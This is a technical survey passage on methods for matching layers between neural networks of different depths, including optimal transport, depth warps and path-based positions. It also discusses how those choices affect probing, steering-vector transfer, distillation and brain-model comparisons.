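The inferred match did best each time, but the differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 1.4 to 3.8 points across five runs. Layer 2 had 200 units in both networks, and an alignment based only on the number of units produced the same match. The advantage may therefore come from combining layers of equal width. Without the rule that fixed the last pair, matching by activations usually paired layers 1, 2 and 3 of one network with the same-numbered layers of the other.

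They also merged a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-34, matching blocks separately within each stage. Before further training, the merged network was 65.7% accurate with their alignment, 64.0% with random order-preserving alignments and 62.4% with blocks matched by index. After further training, all three were between 93.6% and 93.7%. But each stage of ResNet-18 has only two blocks, so fixing the first and last pairs determined the whole alignment without using the activations. When they stopped fixing the last pair, accuracy before further training was 65.6%, which is within the spread of the random alignments.

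### Multi-level optimal transport

Shah and Khosla instead let a layer match several others in different proportions. Their method solves an optimal transport problem at two levels. Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of piles to another with the least effort.

1. **Units.** For each pair of layers, the method matches the units of one with the units of the other. The cost of matching two units depends on how poorly their responses to the same inputs correlate. Every unit has an equal share of its layer's mass, and if the layers have different widths, a unit can divide its share among several partners. The cheapest total is the cost $C_{lm}$ of pairing layer $l$ with layer $m$.
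2. **Layers.** The method then spreads the mass of each layer over the layers of the other network. It chooses the plan $P$ that minimises $\sum_{l,m} C_{lm}P_{lm}$.

For networks with $L$ and $M$ layers, the plan has to satisfy

$$\sum_m P_{lm} = \frac{1}{L}, \qquad \sum_l P_{lm} = \frac{1}{M}, \qquad P_{lm} \ge 0$$

Every layer in the first network therefore sends out the same amount, and every layer in the second receives the same amount, so no single layer can be matched with every layer in the other network. The same plan applies in both directions. If the networks have equally many layers, some optimal plan is always a one-to-one matching. The plan doesn't have to keep the layers in order.

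To score a plan, Shah and Khosla used it to reconstruct each layer of the first network from a weighted mixture of layers in the second. They measured the average correlation between the real and reconstructed units on inputs not used to find the plan. For language models, the inputs were 2,552 short texts, with activations averaged over each text's tokens. They compared the results with those from best-match search and from a control that kept the mixtures but shuffled which layer each one belonged to.

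| First model | Second model | Multi-level transport | Layers shuffled | Best matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

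Multi-level transport did best for every pair of models, but the shuffled version beat best-match search for four of the six pairs. For Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B, multi-level transport scored 0.052 higher than best-match search, and the shuffled version scored 0.031 higher. Most of the improvement for this pair therefore came from something other than finding the right layers. Mixing is the most likely source, since an average of several layers is less noisy than any one of them. When Shah and Khosla kept only the most heavily weighted layer in each mixture, the score fell to 0.345, below that of best-match search.

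Shuffling lowered the score far more in a comparison of human brains. Four people had looked at the same 1,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, and Shah and Khosla treated seven visual regions as the layers. For one pair of people, shuffling the regions lowered the score from 0.244 to 0.135. The method matched each region with the same region in the other brain, as expected, but best-match search did not. Yet best-match search scored the same or slightly higher for all six pairs of people, so a good reconstruction score is not enough to show that the matching is correct.

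For image transformers, multi-level transport beat best-match search on only five of ten pairs of models, and in one case it scored 0.149 against 0.417. Matching individual units is a poor test if two networks hold the same information along different directions. Shah and Khosla therefore added a version that first rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's. This version beat the corresponding best-match search on all ten pairs, and its plans showed clearer diagonals. They thought it would take too much computation to run on the language models, so the scores in the table may understate how much those models share.

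### Why equal masses produce a diagonal

For pairs of language models, the plans had a strong diagonal, but the best matches were noisy. Shah and Khosla concluded that a deeper model spreads the work of one layer of a shallower model over several consecutive layers. But the equal-mass rules would produce this pattern for any two networks whose layers stay in order.

To see why, lay the $L$ layers of one network end to end along a line of length 1, so that each takes up $1/L$ of it. Lay the $M$ layers of the other network along a second line in the same way. If no mass crosses over, the first tenth of the mass on one line must go to the first tenth on the other, the second tenth to the second tenth, and so on. Every point goes to the point at the same fraction, which is proportional mapping. The amount that layer $l$ sends to layer $m$ is the overlap between their slices:

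$$P_{lm} = \text{length of } \left[\frac{l-1}{L},\frac{l}{L}\right] \cap \left[\frac{m-1}{M},\frac{m}{M}\right]$$

The activations do not appear in this formula. They can affect whether the optimal plan keeps the layers in order, but if it does, they do not influence where each layer goes.

The small example shows the effect. Each layer of A has a third of the mass, and each layer of B can receive only a fifth. A1 has one close match, B1, which can take at most (1/5)/(1/3) = 60% of its mass. At least 40% has to go elsewhere, at a much higher cost. For these costs, the cheapest plan is:

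| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60% | 40% | – | – | – |
| A2 | – | 20% | 60% | 20% | – |
| A3 | – | – | – | 40% | 60% |

This is exactly the proportional plan, although the costs favour a different alignment. B2 and B4 both resemble A2 far more than they do any other layer, yet two-thirds of B2's mass comes from A1 and two-thirds of B4's comes from A3.

The spreading is also forced by the number of layers, whatever the two models compute. Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers and Qwen-2.5 3B has 36, so each Llama layer has 1/16 of the mass and each Qwen layer can receive only 1/36. Each Llama layer must therefore spread its mass over at least three Qwen layers.

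The diagonal is still evidence that the layers correspond in order, because the method could have matched them in any order. It cannot independently establish that they correspond in proportion to depth, and it is a poor guide to how strong the ordering is. Suppose two networks have two layers each, and the transport cost is 0.50 per pair when the layers are matched in order and 0.51 when they are matched crosswise. The transport plan will put all the mass on the diagonal, just as it would if the costs were 0.1 and 0.9.

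Shah and Khosla extended the method to a third level, matching checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from two training runs of a very small Pythia model. The matches again fell roughly along a diagonal. Each run had 154 checkpoints, so if the order holds exactly, checkpoint 50 of one run must match checkpoint 50 of the other. The matching could therefore show that one run had learned faster only by putting some checkpoints out of order.

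Giving layers unequal masses would allow a bent alignment. *BERT-EMD* (2020), an earlier method for compressing language models, uses optimal transport with a separate weight for each layer. In the example, giving A2 three-fifths of the mass and A1 and A3 a fifth each would reproduce the result of dynamic time warping. The weights are hard to choose. If the algorithm can set A's weights freely to reduce the transport cost, each layer of B will draw all its mass from its closest partner, as in best-match search.

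### Units spread over a window of layers

All the methods so far assign each layer a single position. But the units in one layer of a shallow network might correspond to units spread over several layers of a deeper one. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalise this idea in an appendix to *Contravariance Theory*, their paper on why networks trained for the same hard task should come to resemble each other.

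A "depth warp" assigns each layer $a$ of network A a window $I(a)$ of layers in network B. The score is the largest fraction of the layer's units that can be matched to distinct partners in the window. A partner must respond to every input in the same way as the original unit, apart from a permitted change of scale. Suppose B is the deeper network and a layer of A has 100 units, of which 60 have partners in layer 5 of B, 30 in layer 6 and 10 in layer 7. The score is 0.6 if the window contains only layer 5, and 1 if it contains layers 5 to 7.

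Yamins and Nayebi prove that such partners exist under certain conditions. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero until their input becomes positive, the proof relies on the kink where a unit switches on. If an exact linear map plus a constant connects the two networks' states at the start of a block, and another connects them at the end, then the kinks of one network must also appear in the other. The theorem also assumes that the units are not redundant, that the window contains all the matching kinks, and that no unit of A has its kinks split among several units of B.

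The theorem assumes the window rather than inferring it from the activations. A window that covers the whole block always contains the right layers, but it gives almost no information about depth. The definition also doesn't require the windows to stay in order, so the window for layer 2 could come before the window for layer 1. Yamins and Nayebi do not test the depth-warp theorem on trained networks. In practice, matches would only be approximate, and a wider window would raise the score simply by including more candidates.

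The approach also applies only to some parts of a transformer. They found meaningful individual units inside the MLPs and meaningful attention heads, but no meaningful individual units in the residual stream. The residual stream's axes can be rotated without changing what the network computes, as long as the surrounding weights change to match. Comparing a window of MLP layers could therefore be informative, but searching for matching coordinates in the residual stream would not be.

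### Position along a path

Another option is to give each layer a position according to how far the network has got with its task. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, treat each representation as a point and the network as a path from the input to the target. For an image classifier, the input is the table of pixels and the target is the table of correct labels. Because CKA is the cosine of an angle, they use the angle itself as the distance:

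$$d(X,Y) = \arccos\big(\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\big)$$

There are at least three ways to turn this into a position. A researcher can add up the lengths of the steps between layers, which gives the distance travelled. Lange and colleagues instead measured each layer's direct distance from the input, as well as its projection onto the shortest route from input to target. If $\tilde G_0$ and $\tilde G_1$ are the normalised similarity tables of the input and the target, and $\Omega$ is the distance between them, the points on that route are

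$$g(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tilde G_0 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tilde G_1$$

A layer's position is the value of $t$, from 0 to 1, for which $g(t)$ is closest to the layer. Layers from two networks correspond if they have the same position.

These definitions can give very different results because the paths are far from straight. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, Lange and colleagues found that neighbouring steps were nearly at right angles. For every 0.1 radians of progress towards the target, a typical block moved about 0.3 radians sideways. Suppose a network takes 16 short steps of equal length, each at right angles to all the others. It is halfway at layer 8 by distance travelled. Its direct distance from the input grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so it is halfway at layer 4 by that measure.

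Distance travelled counts every change in the activations as progress, including changes that don't move them towards the target. It also increases when the researcher takes more readings along a jagged path. Projection counts only movement towards the target, so using it assumes that this movement is the part of the computation worth comparing. Its advantage is that it is zero at every layer before training, whereas the direct distance from the input increases with depth even in an untrained network.

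As with pseudo-depth, layers with the same projection may have little in common. A layer that is equally similar to the input and the target is placed at $t = 0.5$, whether both CKA scores are 0.4 or 0.05.

Lange and colleagues used these measurements to compare ResNets of different widths and depths. The curves overlapped when plotted against relative depth, so the networks seemed to progress evenly over their layers. The curves for four VGG networks did not overlap, and their progress depended much more on layer index. The overlap among ResNets is useful evidence because the method does not force the curves to agree at intermediate depths. However, ResNets designed for CIFAR-10 normally have three stages of equal length, so relative depth and block matching pair their layers in the same way, and either could explain the overlap.

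### How flexible alignment can overfit

A flexible method will always seem to beat proportional mapping on the data used to fit it. In the small example, the midpoint proportional mapping is one of the paths that dynamic time warping searches, so the lowest-cost path could not have cost more than 1.4. Its lower cost is evidence of uneven stretching only if the same path also does better on new inputs.

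The number of candidates grows quickly. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer network gets one partner in a 48-layer network, in order, with both ends fixed. The ten middle layers can go to any ten of the 46 available layers, which gives

$$\binom{46}{10} \approx 4.1 \text{ billion}$$

possible alignments. Many are nearly identical, but the choice still leaves plenty of room to fit noise. Suppose a layer has two equally good partners with a true cost of 0.5, and the measured costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lower of the two measurements will average about 0.472. On new inputs, the cost of the chosen partner will go back to 0.5 on average.

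Restricting the path reduces the problem. *DWA-KD* (2026) does this when aligning the tokens, not the layers, of two language models that split text differently. It allows only paths within a band centred between the proportional diagonal and the position suggested by the models' activations. The band is wider where the activations indicate that position less clearly. A similar band would suit layers, but it would make the alignment more proportional by design, much as the penalty used by Bhattacharya and colleagues does. Researchers testing proportional mapping should therefore check whether the path changes when they widen the band.

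Testing on new inputs reveals alignments that fit noise, but it does not correct a bias in the matching rule. For example, if the rule gives every layer in a network equal mass, any matching that keeps the layers in order will pair them by relative depth, whatever the activations are.

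## Which alignment suits which purpose?

Methods for aligning two networks make different assumptions and fail in different ways. Relative depth, layer index and fixed ends need only layer numbers, so researchers can try them before running either network.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Both networks spread their processing over the layers in the same proportions | Layer counts | None | Pairs layers from different stages if stage lengths differ |
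| Layer index | Early processing takes a fixed number of layers | Layer numbers | None | Leaves the deeper network's last layers without a match |
| Fixed ends, rescaled middle | A few layers at each end do the same job at any depth | Layer counts, number of fixed layers | None | A wrong number of fixed layers shifts every match in the middle |
| Block matching | Both networks have the same stages in the same order | Stage boundaries | Low if the designer set the stages | A misplaced boundary or a missing stage |
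| Functional landmarks | A test marks the same change in both networks | Inputs for the test, often with labels | One test per layer | The landmark moves with the task or the threshold |
| Best-match search | The most similar layers correspond | Activations for the same inputs | One score for every pair of layers | Noise puts matches out of order |
| Monotone alignment | Layers correspond in order, and each has a counterpart | Activations for the same inputs | As above, plus a quick search | Forces a match on layers that have no counterpart |
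| Multi-level optimal transport | Every layer carries equal weight | Activations for the same inputs | Matching units for every pair of layers | Produces proportional matches whenever the order holds |
| Learned mixture of layers | Several layers together can predict one layer | Activations for training and testing | Training a map for each pair of networks | Mixing layers can improve predictions without finding the right match |

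The methods that need activations are worth their cost only when a wrong match could change the result.

### Choosing a layer to probe or steer

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a layer's activations to change the model's output. Probing and steering both require choosing a layer, and a common rule of thumb is to use the layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

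Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported evidence for this rule in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used a model's activations to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average state at the end of the wrong answers from the state at the end of the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored each new answer by how far its state pointed along that direction. On a set of science questions, this method chose the right answer 66.5% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

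They tried seven positions, from 0.60 to 0.90, and concluded that the best layer was at about 65 to 70% of depth in all five models. The table converts the selected fractions into layers by rounding down, as their figures for Llama-3.2-1B imply.

| Model | Layers in model | Selected fraction | Layer | Relative depth of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.65 | 18 | 0.64 |
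| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 (listed as 32) | 0.70 | 19 or 22 | 0.68 or 0.79 |

The two values for Qwen-2.5-7B come from an error in its layer count. Armstrong and colleagues reported 32 layers, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28. If the 32 is only a misprint, they read layer 19, which fits their conclusion. If they used 32 to calculate which layer to read, they read layer 22, at 0.79 of the model's real depth.

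The search range is a bigger problem. The shallowest position tested was 0.60, so the study cannot show that layers at 65 to 70% are better than layers in the middle. Each of the five selected positions was among the three shallowest tested, so the results are better evidence against using very late layers.

The study also provides little evidence that relative depth is the right scale. Four of the five models have between 26 and 32 layers, and a rule such as "use layer 19" would work about as well for those four. Only Llama-3.2-1B is much shallower, and its result is the least reliable. The researchers chose 0.60 for this model using a small validation set, but test accuracy was 44.7% at that depth and 53.2% at 0.75. In the other models, the peak seems fairly flat. A second table gives the best position as 0.70 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 0.75 for Gemma-2-2B, each one step later than in the first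 table. The accuracies in the two tables are within about a point of each other.

A researcher fitting a probe has little need for an alignment rule. Running a text through the model once produces the activations at every layer, and Armstrong and colleagues needed only about 250 such runs, which took less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card. The researcher can fit the probe at every layer and choose one using held-out examples. Steering takes more computation to test because the model has to write new text for each combination of layer and strength, so relative depth is useful for narrowing the search. In an 80-layer model, testing every fourth layer between 0.55 and 0.85 of depth takes seven trials.

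### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

To reuse one model's probe or steering vector in another model, a researcher needs a map between the two models' activations and usually must choose which layers it connects.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) matched layers by the similarity of their activations. They fixed a layer in the smaller model, used SVCCA to look for the most similar layer in the larger one, and then fitted a linear map between the two. SVCCA correlates the main directions of variation in two representations.

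| Smaller model | Larger model | Layer in smaller model | Best match in larger model | Proportional match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small (12 layers) | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 20 | 33 | 32.3 |

The best match was close to proportional depth for the Gemma models but earlier for the other two pairs. In the Pythia pair, it was closer to the same layer number than to the same relative depth. These are only three pairs, and Chen and colleagues left the method's sensitivity to the choice of layer for future work.

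The maps worked well for transferring probes. A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on activations mapped from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering was less reliable. When Chen and colleagues used transferred vectors to make the Gemma models answer in another language, the vectors worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones.

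Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also moved steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. They generally chose layers at similar relative depths, because earlier research had found that layers at different depths behave differently. In one experiment, however, they tried various layers in both models until they found two where steering worked, then fitted the map. This matches layers by function, which is safer when a suitable test is available.

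A successful map between two layers is weak evidence that they are the right layers to pair. In another analysis, Bello and colleagues compared dictionaries of features that other researchers had extracted from layer 20 of each model. A linear map related the two dictionaries much better than it related random tables of numbers, even though layer 20 is at a normalised depth of 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.48 in the larger one.

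The most explicit use of proportional mapping is by Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. For layer $l_t$ of a target model with $L_t$ layers, they took the steering direction from this layer of a source model with $L_s$ layers:

$$l_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\,l_t \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and any result below 1 becomes 1. The direction was the difference in activations between a base model and a version trained further, for example in mathematical reasoning. Adding the direction from Qwen3-4B to the base version of Qwen3-14B raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 61.1% to 71.3%. The 14B model with the further training scored 67.8%.

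This result provides little evidence about the pairing rule. The two models have 36 and 40 layers, so proportional mapping and matching by index never differ by more than four layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues also steered every layer at once, so the result depends less on any single pair.

Researchers can also fit the map without pairing any layers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits it to the two models' unembedding vectors, which convert the final state into a score for each token. Steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version. The researcher still has to choose where to add the vector, but that choice doesn't affect the map.

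The best direct comparison of pairing rules comes from Sudakov and colleagues, whose MATCHA method learns a mixture of layers for each prompt. They trained probes to detect when a model was answering trivia questions incorrectly, then applied each probe to activations mapped from a different model. The scores below are AUC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
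|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth, one shared map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Distance from output, one shared map | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Relative depth, separate linear maps | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Mixture weighted by CKA | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

Relative depth with a shared map was the strongest of the simpler methods overall, and it almost equalled MATCHA when the activations came from a larger model. Shared and separate maps pair the same layers, but their results differ by about 0.05 to 0.06, which is more than MATCHA gained over the shared map. The method of converting activations can therefore matter more than the choice of layers to pair. The separate maps probably overfitted, because the layers had more units than there were training conversations (1,030).

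For models from the same family, it is sensible to start with the layer at the same relative depth and test a few layers on either side. A learned mixture is more attractive for models from different families, where it had the largest advantage in predicting activations.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student always learns from the teacher's outputs, and researchers can also train its inner layers to resemble some of the teacher's. They usually choose evenly spaced teacher layers. If the teacher has 12 layers and the student has three, the student's layers could learn from teacher layers 4, 8 and 12, which have the same values of $l/L$.

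*Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (Yu, Wen and Mou, 2025) compared this choice with deliberately odd ones, such as matching the layers in reverse, in random order, or all to the teacher's middle layer. The table shows results for three of the paper's six tasks. The first two results are accuracy in per cent, on judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. The third is a translation score (BLEU). The students started from either random weights or weights copied from the teacher.

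| Pairing | Inference, random | Inference, copied | Reviews, random | Reviews, copied | Translation, random | Translation, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inner layers | 63.2 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 8.02 | 22.36 |
| Evenly spaced | 72.5 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 92.3 | 18.13 | 22.65 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 17.15 | 21.57 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 91.4 | 17.16 | 21.89 |
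| Random order | 71.2 | 79.3 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 16.70 | 22.04 |

Even the reversed pairing usually helped. When students started from random weights, the differences between pairings were much smaller than the benefit of matching inner layers at all. The exception was writing sentences from tables of data, where every pairing made these students worse.

Yu and colleagues explained the similar results with geometry. For example, if the student's representation is a point at (0, 0) and two teacher layers are at (10, 0) and (10, 4), the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the student to each layer is 0.93, so learning from either layer moves the student in nearly the same direction. They measured these angles on two of their tasks, and most were less than 90 degrees. The explanation is plausible, but they did not change the angles to see whether the choice of layer then mattered.

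The choice seems to matter a little. Evenly spaced layers gave the best result on five of the six tasks when students started from copied weights, the more practical method, but on only one when they started from random weights. Students in the main experiments had three layers (or three in each half, for models that generated text). Yu and colleagues also tried other student depths, but their teachers had only 12 layers (or 12 in each half), so the results may not apply to a student with 20 or 30 layers.

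Other work on distillation also finds that the choice of layers makes a modest difference. *DistillLens* (2026) trains the student to match the logit lens predictions at five intermediate layers. Spreading these layers through the network worked better than using the first five or the last five, but all three choices clearly improved on matching only the final output.

Block matching did better than even spacing in *CompoDistill* (2025), which trains small models for images and text to copy a larger model's attention patterns. Matching layers in blocks also beat an adaptive method that paired each student layer with the most similar teacher layer located after the previous student layer's match. This is not strong evidence against monotone alignment, because the adaptive method matches layers one at a time. If it paired the first student layer with layer 20 of a 24-layer teacher, only the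 last four teacher layers would be left for all the other student layers. Dynamic time warping avoids this problem.

These results can't show which layers correspond naturally, because distillation trains the student's layers to resemble whichever teacher layers the researcher chose. Evenly spaced layers are a good default, and a more elaborate alignment is worth using only if it beats them by more than the variation between training runs.

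### Comparing networks with brains

Researchers also use relative depth to ask whether a network goes through the same stages as a brain. Some of their claims depend only on the order of the layers, while others depend on how depth is scaled.

Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, compared image models with EEG recordings from people looking at 55 street scenes in Berlin. EEG measures electrical activity at the scalp and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. For each layer, Tan and Deng calculated how much the scenes differed from one another, and compared this with how much the brain's responses differed at each moment. They then estimated when each layer matched the brain best. Deeper layers matched later responses in 9 of 11 models, with an average rank correlation of 0.66.

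A rank correlation within one network depends only on the order of its layers. If $d_i$ is the difference between a layer's rank by depth and its rank by response time, and there are $n$ layers with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five layers match the brain best at 180, 210, 240, 230 and 300 milliseconds. Only the third and fourth are out of order, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9. Replacing relative depth with the layer number, or with its square, would not change the ranks. The average of 0.66 is therefore evidence for a shared order of processing, but not for proportional mapping.

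In six of the nine transformers that Tan and Deng compared layer by layer, the layer most similar to the brain's overall response was layer 8 of 12 or layer 16 of 24, both at a normalised depth of 0.67. These six include a 12-layer and a 24-layer model from each of the CLIP and DINOv2 families, and matching by index would not have aligned the best layers within either pair. But Tan and Deng read only four evenly spaced layers and the final embedding from each transformer, so the true peaks could be several layers away. Even the best model's similarity to the brain response was only about half of the agreement between one participant and the rest.

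Studies of language models show less agreement about where the peak is. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used fMRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Most found the best match in the intermediate layers, but one, by Antonello and colleagues, found that LLaMA models peaked in relatively early layers and OPT models about three-quarters of the way through. They suggested that LLaMA's larger training set was responsible. López-Cardona and colleagues advised treating such effects of depth as qualitative patterns, since the studies used different data and methods.

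The review also gives an example of how the counting rule can change the conclusion. Whisper, a speech recognition model, has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes text. In Antonello and colleagues' study, Whisper's match with the brain kept improving with depth, probably because they used only the encoder. The end of the encoder is at position 1 if researchers count only the encoder's layers, but at 0.5 if they also count a decoder with the same number of layers.

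*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found no simple hierarchy. The researchers used each layer of a 12-layer multilingual BERT model to predict activity in 416 brain regions, recorded with fMRI while people listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. If depth in the model followed the brain's hierarchy, early layers should best predict sensory regions, and later layers should best predict regions that combine information over longer periods. Instead, most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well, and the preferred layers did not form a consistent pattern across the three languages.

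This was not because the layers were identical, since their CKA similarity fell as they got further apart. Yang and colleagues suggested that all the layers keep the information about word meanings that predicts brain activity. GPT-2 gave similar results. Mistral's layers differed more, but only in some regions, and neither model showed a simple progression.

The method could partly explain the absence of a hierarchy. fMRI is too slow to separate rapid steps in processing, and Yang and colleagues gave the models only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average. Later layers may contribute more when they can use a longer passage. Still, when all the layers predict a region about equally well, it matters little which one predicts it best, and rescaling depth won't make that more informative.

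### Plotting trends across many models

Relative depth is enough for a plot if the conclusion would hold however the axis was stretched, provided the layers stayed in order. For example, the conclusion might be that accuracy rises and then falls, that a curve has two peaks, or that one property becomes readable before another in every model. Claims about positions, slopes and averages over depth need more support because they depend on how the axis is scaled.

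Suppose a probe for some property is 50% accurate in the first 10 layers of two networks and 90% accurate in every later layer. Its average accuracy is 70% in a 20-layer network and 85% in an 80-layer one. A researcher who compared the averages might conclude that the deeper network represents the property better, although the probe reaches 90% accuracy after 10 layers in both.

With many models, a researcher can also test the scale directly by plotting the layer number of each peak against the number of layers and fitting a line:

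$$\text{peak layer} = a + bL$$

Under proportional mapping, $a$ is 0. If the peak stays at the same layer number, $b$ is 0, and if it stays at the same distance from the output, $b$ is 1. Applying this test to the five models that Armstrong and colleagues studied, with layer 19 as the peak for Qwen-2.5-7B, gives $a = -2.0$ and $b = 0.72$, which is close to proportional. But moving Llama-3.2-1B's peak to layer 12, where its test accuracy was higher, gives $a = 4.0$ and $b = 0.51$. Because this one change makes the relationship look much less proportional, a convincing test would need more models and a wider range of depths.

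### What a study should report

A study that compares layers by relative depth should report enough for readers to try another alignment:

- **Layer numbers.** Give the layer and the total, such as "layer 19 of 28", and say whether the count starts at 0 or 1 and includes the embedding.
- **The formula.** State how the position was calculated, what counted as a layer and how fractions were rounded.
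- **The search.** List the layers tested, and say if the best one was at the edge of the range.
- **Individual curves.** Show one curve per network, even if the main plot shows an average.
- **One alternative alignment.** Repeat the main comparison with a method that could give a different answer.

The best alternative to relative depth depends on the networks. For ResNets it is block matching, because the stage boundaries are already known. For two transformers of very different depths, matching by layer index needs no extra computation and gives clearly different pairs from relative depth. For transformers of equal depth, the two methods give the same pairs, so the alternative has to use landmarks or the activations. If the conclusion changes with the alignment, the study should report both results.
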